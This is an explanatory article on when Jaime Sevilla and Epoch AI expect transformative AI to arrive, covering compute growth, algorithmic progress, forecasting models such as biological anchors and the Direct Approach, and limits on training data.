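# Jaime Sevilla on when transformative AI will arrive

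## Who is Jaime Sevilla, and what is he forecasting?

Jaime Sevilla is a Spanish researcher who measures the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) and tries to forecast where it leads. He co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on AI models and the hardware behind them, and is now its chief executive officer, according to Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page. He has named dates by which AI might do the work that people now do. These dates are easy to misread, partly because they refer to different events and because Epoch's models and Sevilla's colleagues have produced dates of their own.

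### The database and Epoch AI

Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and took degrees in mathematics and computer engineering at the Complutense University. In a TIME profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, Will Henshall (2024) traced Epoch's beginnings to 2020, when Sevilla started a PhD in AI at the University of Aberdeen and COVID-19 restrictions kept him at home. He noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. His first collaborator was Pablo Villalobos, who as a high-school student had heard Sevilla give a talk on rationality and AI. The two went through hundreds of papers in their spare time and recorded how much computing power and data went into each significant model. Sevilla then paused his PhD and called for volunteers.

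In February 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which estimated how much computation it had taken to train each of 123 milestone systems, the earliest from 1952. (The best-known earlier analysis, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in 2018, covered 15.) Sevilla's group found that the amount doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with Moore's law, and roughly every 6 months after that. They also proposed a third era, beginning in late 2015 with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, in which large companies trained a few models using far more computation than the existing trend. They were less sure of this era because they had picked out the large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards, and there were fewer than 20 of them.

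The paper spread quickly, Sevilla looked for donors, and in April 2022 the volunteers became an organisation, Epoch. He told Henshall that he wanted to do for AI what William Nordhaus did for climate change. Nordhaus, an economist, won a Nobel prize for models that combine the climate and the economy. Sevilla said Nordhaus "set the basis for rigorous study and thoughtful action guided by evidence". Climate economists call these integrated assessment models, and in March 2025 Epoch followed Nordhaus's method by publishing one for AI automation, named GATE, with Sevilla among its nine authors.

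### Compute, FLOP and algorithmic progress

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until it performs well on a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies widely used in 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A hundred days is about 10⁷ seconds, so one H100 running at full speed for that long performs about 10²² FLOP.

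Companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train their models. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an October 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, Sevilla told Daniel Filan how Epoch estimates it. For Google's Gemini Ultra, his team first guessed how many chips Google had used and for how long. They then made a second estimate by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they already knew. The two methods roughly agreed, at around 5×10²⁵ FLOP, though Sevilla warned that the figure could be off by a factor of five. At the growth rate he gave in the same interview, a fivefold error equals a little over a year of growth. An error of that size hardly matters for a trend that spans decades, but it makes it hard to tell whether growth slowed last year.

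Sevilla put the rate at about 4x a year, which is equivalent to the 6-month doubling time in the 2022 paper. He prefers to count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because growth rates then add instead of multiplying. Fourfold growth is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so a thousandfold increase, or three orders of magnitude, takes about five years.

Models also improve because researchers find better methods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes these gains, usually called algorithmic progress, as improvements that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Sevilla told Filan that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models was falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a score that takes 9×10²⁴ FLOP today would take 3×10²⁴ in a year and 10²⁴ the year after. Combined with the growth in compute itself, this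 gives a company at the frontier the same gain each year as a twelvefold increase in compute would have given it with the old methods. Forecasters call this combined quantity effective compute.

The second rate is much less certain than the first. Epoch's researchers estimated it by fitting equations to models that other people had trained. Filan recalled their result as the required compute halving about every 8 months, with error bars from 5 to 14 months, which works out to a yearly decline of between 1.8x and 5x. The method also assumes that a new technique helps a small model as much as a large one, which Sevilla himself called arguably unrealistic. In a later post, Epoch AI estimated that the required compute falls several-fold each year, "possibly even ten times or more".

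### What Epoch measures now

The original database is still central to the work. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026. That is slightly above Sevilla's 2024 figure. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra.

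Epoch has also built a much broader set of measurements. It estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, and that a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. It also tracks individual data centres and scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering; models without that ability had gained 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166. Some of the work now concerns people. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a December 2026 finding that US adults correctly identify AI-generated images from recent models only 54% of the time.

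Donors fund part of Epoch's work, and clients, including AI companies, fund the rest. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known mathematics test. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla conceded that it had been a mistake to disclose the source of the money only to contributors who asked. He also said that Epoch is neutral on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and that its staff were split on the question.

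### Four events that people date

A forecast of "when AI arrives" means little unless the forecaster defines what counts as arrival. Sevilla and Epoch have given dates for at least four different milestones.

- Transformative AI is AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. Epoch AI used this definition in 2023 for its Direct Approach model, which extrapolates trends in computing power.
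- AI that takes over scientific and technological progress from humans was Filan's definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence) when he asked Sevilla for a date in 2024. Most people use AGI more loosely, for AI about as capable as people across most tasks.
- Full cognitive automation is the point at which AI can do every mental task that people do, as cheaply as a person. Sevilla and Edelman used this milestone in September 2025, when Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and trends, recorded a podcast forecasting AI progress to 2040.
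- Automation of all human labour adds physical work, and so needs robots as well as software.

The last two can be years apart. In the podcast, the pair cited an Epoch estimate that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks that could be done entirely remotely. The rest requires manual work or at least someone on site, and factories would need time to build enough robots even if the software were ready.

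Transformative AI could plausibly come before full cognitive automation, since a system might remake the economy while failing at some mental tasks. Transformative AI is defined by what AI could do if widely used, so a forecaster could be right about the date and still see little change in that year's economic statistics. The definition of full cognitive automation instead includes a condition on price, so an AI that can do every office job at ten times the salary doesn't count.

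### Mode and median

In the 2025 podcast, Sevilla gave 2034 as his "modal" date for full cognitive automation, meaning the single most likely date. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The two are the same for a symmetrical bell curve, but AI forecasts are usually lopsided because the event cannot come earlier than now and can come almost indefinitely late.

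Here is an invented forecast, not Sevilla's, that shows how far apart they can fall.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 12% | 12% |
| 2031–2035 | 22% | 34% |
| 2036–2040 | 12% | 46% |
| 2041–2045 | 8% | 54% |
| 2046–2050 | 7% | 61% |
| 2051–2055 | 6% | 67% |
| 2056–2060 | 5% | 72% |
| After 2060, or never | 28% | 100% |

The most likely five-year window is 2031–2035, so the mode is about 2033. The last row has a higher probability, but it covers all of time after 2060. The running total reaches 50% halfway through the 2041–2045 window, so the median is about 2043. This person thinks there is only about a one-in-three chance of seeing AI by the end of 2035, so a journalist who wrote that they "expect AI by 2033" would be reporting the mode correctly but could mislead readers.

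Near the end of the podcast, Sevilla said his median was substantially later than his mode, "potentially a decade later", because he could see more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up.

Sevilla arrived at his modal story by asking at each stage what was most likely to happen next. A story built this way can be unlikely overall even if each step is likely. If five steps each have a 70% chance of going as expected, all five do so only about 17% of the time. He accepted this and called the exact story very unlikely.

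### Whose date is it?

Dates that circulate under Sevilla's name, or Epoch's, come from three places, and only one of them is Sevilla's own judgement.

Some are the outputs of models. Henshall reported that an Epoch model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033. This was the Direct Approach model, whose builders had warned readers not to take its outputs as their "all-things-considered views". Such a model calculates what follows if certain trends continue, and its builders may well doubt that they will. Epoch AI attached a similar warning to its 2023 review of other people's forecasts, in which staff members rated how much they trusted each one.

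In the TIME profile, Sevilla stressed that his Epoch colleagues' personal predictions for transformative AI ranged from ten years away to a century away. When the article was first published on 5 June 2024, it gave the nearest prediction as one year away, which TIME corrected to ten the next day. The original wording implied that someone at Epoch expected an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution by mid-2025, whereas the corrected range begins around 2034.

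In March 2025, two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, recorded a conversation that gives some idea of what lay behind that range. Barnett thought their views were near opposite ends of opinion at Epoch. They compared their medians for a different event, economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of consecutive years. Erdil's was about 35 years and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett's figure fits the corrected TIME range fairly well. Erdil's is far short of a century, though 5% growth is a lower bar than an industrial revolution.

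The range has probably shifted since, if only because Epoch's staff has changed. Erdil and Barnett have left. Two co-founders have also left. Marius Hobbhahn started the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Tamay Besiroglu left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate work.

Sevilla gave no date of his own in the TIME profile. Four months later, he discussed with Filan a range of possible compute requirements and how quickly the world might cross it. The 2034 date came only in the podcast with Edelman. There he started to call their joint scenario "the default Epoch model", but withdrew the name because he wasn't sure the rest of their colleagues would agree with it.

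## What did Epoch's 2023 work on timelines find?

In January 2023, more than two years before he named 2034, Sevilla, Keith Wynroe and David Atkinson published a literature review for Epoch AI that compared ten of other people's forecasts of transformative AI or AGI. The Future Matters newsletter issue *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in* called it the best summary of the subject then available.

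Five of the forecasts came from explicit models, which calculate a date from stated assumptions. The other five were judgments by individuals or groups. The authors also divided the models into inside-view models, which use details of AI itself, such as trends in compute and algorithms, and outside-view models, which use base rates (how often comparable things have happened before).

| Forecast | Kind | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
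|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Ajeya Cotra) | Inside view | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors (Tom Davidson) | Outside view | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Outside view | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | Outside view | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside view | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
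| *Weighted average of models* | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus (public forecasting site) | Judgment | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | Judgment | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky's personal forecast | Judgment | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | Judgment | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
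| *Weighted average of judgments* | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

### From ratings to weights

The weights came from eight members of Epoch's staff, who rated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. (Well-calibrated forecasters are right about 70% of the time when they say 70%.) Epoch scaled each person's ratings to add up to 1 and averaged them. Opinions varied a lot, with one person giving the biological anchors model 0.83 and another giving it 0.14.

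The authors then fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and combined the curves. They treated the models as rival hypotheses and took an ordinary weighted average, so a model with a weight of 0.50 counts for as much as all the others together. For the judgments, they took the geometric mean of the odds. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 30%. Their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean of those is 1 to 3, or 25%. They warned that the models' combined date depended heavily on the weights, and even more on the averaging method.

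### Biological anchors and semi-informative priors

Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reasoned that nature has already produced general intelligence, so the computation nature used is a clue to how much engineers will need. One of her anchors is the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, and another is all the computation evolution needed to produce that brain. Others start from the size of the human brain or genome. For these, she also had to guess how long a stretch of thinking the AI would have to master, from seconds to years. The anchors run from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP. Cotra weighted them into a single distribution, then projected how much compute a developer could afford each year, based on trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution that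 lies below the compute affordable by then.

According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's median ranged from 2040 under her aggressive settings to 2090 under her conservative ones.

Davidson asked what someone should believe if they knew only when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet succeeded. He started with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that something will happen when it never has before. After n failures, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year since 1956 (the usual birth date of the field) counts as a failed attempt, the rule gives about a 20% chance of success in the 16 years after 2020. But it also implies, absurdly, that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in the first year.

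Davidson therefore used a more general version, in which the forecaster picks the first-year chance. If that chance is 1 in 300 (an illustrative figure, not Davidson's), the chance of success is about 4% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Davidson also tried other definitions of an attempt, such as a year of one researcher's work, which makes attempts accumulate faster as the field grows. His best guess was an 8% chance of success by 2036.

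Cotra's model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and Davidson's gives 6%. By 2050, the figures are 47% and 11%. Between those dates, affordable compute passes through the middle of Cotra's range for how much is needed, and each order of magnitude adds to the probability. In Davidson's model, a long run of failures is evidence that the problem is hard, so the chance per attempt is small and keeps shrinking. His calculation does not take into account how good AI systems have become. The review suggests that the long tails of the outside-view models correspond to futures in which AI still needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. The gap of well over half a century between the medians is therefore mostly a disagreement about whether more compute and steadily improving versions of known methods will be enough.

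### The Samotsvety forecast

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters picked for their results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Its forecast is not based on a formula. Members met on 21 January 2023, at Epoch's request, to update their dates for the review (Samotsvety, 2023). Eight of them forecast when AI would first be able to pass an "adversarial" Turing test, in which the judges try hard to identify the machine, and the competing human is in the top 5% and can consult experts.

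Samotsvety's own aggregate gave a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. Epoch's median of 2043 comes from the same eight forecasts, which Epoch refitted with its own curves. The new dates were much earlier than Samotsvety's September 2022 dates, and Samotsvety attributed a large part of the change to its team's move from outside-view to inside-view reasoning. That move makes the forecast less independent of models like Cotra's than its separate place in the table suggests.

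### Objections, and what the review shows about Sevilla

The rest of the judgments overlap in the same way, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Cotra appears twice, and her personal forecast is an update of her own model. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the upper half of the table.

The forecasts are also for different events, as the authors conceded, so the averages mix them together. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* found the Turing test an odd milestone. Judges might still find ways to spot a machine long after AI had transformed the economy, and a machine that fooled them might be too expensive to replace anyone.

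When Epoch posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader questioned the averaging. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software, could succeed or fail whatever happens with machine learning, so it isn't really a rival hypothesis to the others. Someone replied that the outside-view models already cover every route to AI, including emulation. That is true, but the average is still flawed because it counts emulation more than once. The error is small because emulation has a weight of only 0.03. Another reader asked about market data, because investors did not seem to expect AI soon. The answer was that a full forecast based on interest rates would require assumptions about economic growth after AI arrives, and that nobody seemed to have made one.

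A third reader noticed that the two combined medians, 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments, were 44 years apart and asked how much weight each should get. The authors had described the models as a way to form a starting opinion and the judgments as closer to a final one, which favours 2045, but they never merged the two medians.

Epoch's 2023 work does not show when Sevilla himself expected transformative AI to arrive. He and his co-authors wrote that they did not necessarily endorse the forecasts' conclusions, and the published ratings identify the eight raters only by number. The work shows only that some members of his team gave inside-view and outside-view models equal weight, while the rest preferred the inside view.

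### The Direct Approach

In February 2023 Matthew Barnett proposed an alternative to Cotra's model in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*. He wanted to use measurements of language models instead of comparisons to brains and evolution. He and Tamay Besiroglu developed the idea at Epoch as the Direct Approach.

Developers score a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses. It became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built to test it:

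L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. E is a floor that corresponds roughly to the unpredictability of human writing. No finite model reaches this floor, so Barnett had to decide how close a model needed to get.

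He did this with a guessing game in which a judge reads text and tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. The gap between the model's loss and the floor determines how much text a perfect judge needs to be, say, 90% sure. If the gap halves, the judge needs twice as much text. Epoch's staff guessed that human judges need about 53 times as much as a perfect judge. Barnett argued that if a judge would need more text than a whole scientific paper contains, the model must be able to write papers as well as a scientist, because any incompetence would help the judge identify it.

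Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which puts its loss about 0.25 above the floor. A perfect judge could tell its text from a human's after about 7 tokens, and a human judge after about 375, or a few paragraphs. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, 15 times as many, so a model would need a gap 15 times smaller to pass for human over a whole paper. With the published exponents, doubling the length over which a model passes for human takes roughly 90 times as much compute. Chinchilla took about 6×10²³ FLOP to train, and a model that passed for a whole paper would need about 3×10³¹. Barnett's central range was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, using 2022 algorithms.

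Epoch AI estimated a date by projecting spending on training, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, then finding the year when effective compute passed the amount required for transformative AI. Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, reported the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033. Epoch's page for the model now gives a median of 2029. The page's list of changes includes faster assumed growth in spending and algorithms from October 2023, but doesn't show when or why the median changed.

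The date is sensitive to guesses that nobody has tested. Convergence Analysis changed the inputs in *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024). The median moved from 2033 to 2057 if the model had to pass for human over ten papers' worth of text instead of one. It moved to 2076 if human judges were only two to five times slower than perfect ones.

One of Barnett's readers objected that most science requires observing the world, which a model can't do just by reading text. Barnett agreed that good reasoning might not transform the economy immediately, and called his own assumption that it would "questionable". He defended the method as a way to find an upper bound, since a model that passes for a scientist must be competent, but passing isn't necessary for competence. Under a later post, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, a commenter complained that he was treating this upper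 bound as a full forecast. Barnett replied that his own estimate was lower than the raw output, at around 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. Epoch had made a similar correction by cutting the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP by two sevenths, which lowers a requirement of 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰.

Sevilla interpreted the compute figures the same way when Filan asked about them in October 2024. He said that imitating someone's writing perfectly is much harder than writing something useful. He also cautioned against taking the numbers very seriously, since they hold only if scaling laws continue for another ten orders of magnitude, which he called a big "if".

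An upper bound on the compute required suggests that AI could come sooner than the model implies. But Besiroglu told Henshall that Epoch's researchers tended to expect slower progress than the model projected, and the personal predictions that Sevilla reported a few months later began at about the model's median. These positions are compatible because the date also depends on future spending and algorithms. A forecaster can think the model overestimates the compute required and still expect AI to arrive later than the model projects.

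### The forecasts since 2023

Most revised forecasts have moved earlier. Henshall reported that AI Impacts repeated its survey in autumn 2023 and found a median of 2047, down from about 2060 a year before. Cotra's personal median had already dropped to 2040 by the time of the review.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judged that the median forecast from Cotra's original model was about twenty years too late, although most of the model's assumptions had held up well. Cotra had roughly foreseen the growth in spending and the fall in hardware prices. She underestimated algorithmic progress, the part of the model on which she said she had spent the least time. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, and assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. The essay put her estimate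 at about 30% a year, compared with an actual gain of about 200%.

With the smaller errors added, effective compute grew about 10.7x a year instead of the 3.6x Cotra had expected. At a steady 10.7x, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 12 years to close, compared with about 22 years at 3.6x. In 2023 Davidson also published a compute-based model, separate from his semi-informative priors, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into it in 2025, the median moved to 2030. These corrections concern only how fast compute grows. How much compute AI will need is still a guess, and the essay left open whether Cotra's anchors were well chosen or lucky.

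## How does he get from computing power to a date?

In the October 2024 AXRP interview, after ruling out amounts that seemed too small or too large, Sevilla gave his own guess at how much compute AI will need, a range spanning ten orders of magnitude. When Filan asked whether AGI was five years away or fifty, Sevilla compared his compute range with a rough forecast of how fast compute would grow, but he did not give a median.

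### From 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ FLOP

Sevilla was estimating the training compute needed for AI that could be "a fellow worker in the economy". He thought 10²⁶ FLOP was probably too little, because developers had almost reached it and he didn't think such AI was about to appear.

For the upper end, he turned to Cotra's evolution anchor, which he put at about 10⁴⁰ FLOP. He argued that with that much compute, hardware would no longer be the obstacle, though researchers might still lack the techniques to use it. He allowed that evolution might have been lucky, in which case a cautious figure would be 10⁴² or even 10⁴³. But he thought engineers could probably do better than evolution with current techniques, so 10⁴⁰ seemed too high. He settled on a "pretty uniform" distribution between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ or so.

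Sevilla's distribution is uniform in that each order of magnitude of compute has the same probability, 10%. Going from 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ FLOP adds a billion times more compute than going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, but under his distribution both steps are equally likely to produce the AI in question.

Both limits are rough. The lower one shows only that the models of 2024 weren't good enough, and Sevilla gave no calculation for reducing the upper one from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁶. He took some encouragement from an old forecast, which he tentatively attributed to Ray Kurzweil, that computers would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s and pass the Turing test. That had more or less happened. But people remember this forecast because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence for other comparisons with biology.

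He also applied the same limits to Filan's AGI, although taking over science from humans sounds harder than being a useful colleague.

Developers have since passed the lower limit. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to New York Times figures cited in Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026).

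### Why compute growth should slow after 2030

Sevilla expected training compute to keep growing 4x a year until about the end of the decade, when the largest run would use around 10²⁹ FLOP. After that, he said, growth has to slow down.

His main reason was that spending could not keep growing so fast. The compute a dollar buys had grown by only about 35% a year, which accounted for 0.13 of the 0.6 orders of magnitude that training runs were gaining each year. Bigger budgets explained most of the rest. A company can keep multiplying its budget while the budget is small, but the size of the economy eventually limits it, and the economy grows about 3% a year. Sevilla made an exception for the case where AI is already speeding up economic growth.

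The supply of chips is also a limit. Nvidia was selling about a million H100s a year, and a year's worth running together for 100 days would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, devoted only about 5% of its most advanced production to Nvidia's AI chips. Sevilla thought it could plausibly raise that share tenfold, which would allow 10²⁹ FLOP, or perhaps 10³⁰ with better chips and some stockpiling. But no developer would get every chip, since rivals want them and companies also need chips to serve their users. A second tenfold increase would exceed TSMC's current advanced capacity, so it would require more factories and more lithography machines, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the advanced machines.

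In September 2025, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, by his colleagues at Epoch AI, also projected training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The computers for one such run would cost over $100 billion and draw gigawatts of power, which Epoch considered daunting but achievable.

Chip sales suggest that the squeeze could start sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold is growing 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If the largest training runs grow 4x a year while chip sales grow 2.5x, those runs take up a 60% larger share of the supply every year. That can go on for a while, because the share starts small. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3x a year.

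### A worked example

The median in this example is calculated from Sevilla's range and his forecast for 2030, both taken at face value. He didn't give a median or do this arithmetic himself.

Three of the ten orders of magnitude in his range lie below 10²⁹ FLOP, the compute available by 2030, so there is a 30% chance that this will be enough. The midpoint of the range is 10³¹ FLOP, a hundred times more. How long it takes to get from 10²⁹ to 10³¹ depends on how sharply growth slows.

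| Growth in compute after 2030 | Time to go from 10²⁹ to 10³¹ FLOP | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | About 3 years | 2033 |
| 2x a year | About 7 years | 2037 |
| 3% a year | Over 150 years | After 2180 |

So the same beliefs about AI can produce a median in the early 2030s or in the late 22nd century. Sevilla told Filan that compute might grow by another ten orders of magnitude "or something" between 2030 and 2050. That averages 3.2x a year, which is hardly a slowdown, and would give a median of 2034. But it was a loose guess. That growth would bring training runs to 10³⁹ FLOP, and Sevilla immediately added that anyone using more than 10³⁶ FLOP a year "might just melt the earth".

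The table also assumes that methods stay the same, but better algorithms would make every date earlier. If Sevilla's range refers to 2024 methods, algorithmic progress at his rate of threefold a year would cut the computing power needed about 700-fold by 2030. A task that needed 10³¹ FLOP would then need little more than 10²⁸, and the median would come before 2030. Sevilla didn't say whether his range already allowed for better methods.

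The shift may be smaller. Sevilla suspected that algorithmic progress depends heavily on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. He had heard of labs that held back from hiring because new researchers would use up scarce chips. If he is right, algorithmic progress will slow when compute growth does.

The threefold rate may also be too high for some kinds of training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 1.9x a year. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, so they would miss techniques that help only large models.

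### Will the data run out?

Filan's main objection was that developers would run out of text long before they reached the middle of Sevilla's range. He cited *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper Sevilla co-wrote, which forecast that models would be training on roughly all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Filan took 2028 as the likely year.

Sevilla worked out in the interview how large a model that text could support. He put the indexed web at about 400 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb, a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, so this is enough text for 20 trillion parameters. Training compute is roughly six times the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters:

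6 × (4×10¹⁴) × (2×10¹³) ≈ 5×10²⁸ FLOP

About 73% of Sevilla's distribution lies above that figure. Filan concluded that AGI requires at least one more big idea.

Sevilla replied that the idea might not have to be very big: "it might be just 'use synthetic data', and it works". Synthetic data is training material that AI models produce themselves. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, he said, and at that rate they would match the size of the indexed web in about ten years. He said nobody yet knew how useful this output would be. Some experiments had found "model collapse", in which models get worse when they train on the output of other models. He was more hopeful about fields such as mathematics and programming, where a developer can have a model attempt many problems and then train on the correct answers.

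He expected less from images and video. They might triple the supply of data, and since the amount of compute that can be used well rises with the square of the data, that would allow about one order of magnitude more compute, or a couple more years of scaling. More broadly, he argued that companies would put serious money into finding more text once it became scarcer than chips. Chips had been scarcer until then, so companies had managed with datasets that engineers had put together more or less in their free time.

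AI companies have started buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report from July 2026. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reported that Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training data that specialists help to design, tripled its valuation within a year to over $3.5 billion. Text is scarcer in some languages, such as Chinese, which accounts for only 1.3% of web content. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) described a government plan to build national datasets by 2028.

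Synthetic data is also now common. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, lists synthetic questions and answers among the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens, although web pages are still the largest part. Epoch AI said in its 2025 report that the usefulness of synthetic data had become better established since reasoning models arrived, and that a data bottleneck "seems surmountable", though hard to rule out.

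*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that the shortage has already begun, and that leading developers are now limited more by good text than by compute. Its experiments imitated this shortage by giving small models (up to 2 billion parameters) a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The models learned more when they also trained on synthetic text based closely on the originals. The paper concludes that developers have underused human text rather than exhausted it.

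None of this has yet tested Sevilla's reply at the scale Filan had in mind. By the same rule of thumb, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens, or a seventh of the indexed web. Filan's limit is 5×10²⁸ FLOP, which a developer would reach in about 2029 at Sevilla's growth rate. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the data available by 2030, including images and video but not synthetic data, would support runs of between 6×10²⁸ and 2×10³² FLOP. The low figure is just above Filan's limit, and the high one is past the midpoint of Sevilla's range.

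### Erdil's case for about twenty years

Ege Erdil took the data problem more seriously. In April 2025, while he was still at Epoch, Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until AI automates all remote work, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. (A month or so earlier, he had told Barnett 30 years.)

Erdil estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and assumed that AI would have taken over this work once revenue reached that amount. Nvidia's revenue would get there in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. But since early 2023 it had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a projection between these two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He pointed to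 internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

He then checked the date against the compute needed to run AI rather than train it. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the brains of everyone alive perform about 10²⁵ in total. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4×10²¹. Erdil expected AI to need at least as much compute as the people it replaced, because models still learn less from each example than people do. He calculated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year would buy ten times the computing power of all human brains.

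Revenue has so far grown faster than this case requires. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's grew even faster. Erdil had already admitted one mistake of this kind. In November 2023 he guessed that leading labs might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years, and OpenAI passed the lower figure in under three. The slower growth in chip sales since 2023 fits his argument better.

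### Barnett's case for ten to fifteen

In his conversation with Erdil, Barnett defended his shorter median by counting the kinds of task that AI had mastered. It had mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s and language in the early 2020s, and was mastering mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four areas remained, he reasoned, AI might master them in another 10 to 15 years.

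Erdil replied that those three successes had taken about nine orders of magnitude of growth in compute, and that only a little over three more orders of magnitude were likely by 2030, which might bring one more success. Barnett called this "a very good point", but he remained more impressed than Erdil by how quickly models beat each new test, and more hopeful that skills learned in one area would carry over to others.

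They disagreed most about agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adjust it when something goes wrong. In spring 2025, models that could solve hard mathematics problems still got lost in the caves of a Pokémon game. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of data from AI systems carrying out plans would be enough to fix this, but nobody had such data or knew what it would cost. Barnett suggested recording people at work, then letting models practise and training them on the attempts that succeeded. This is close to what Sevilla had told Filan about mathematics and programming.

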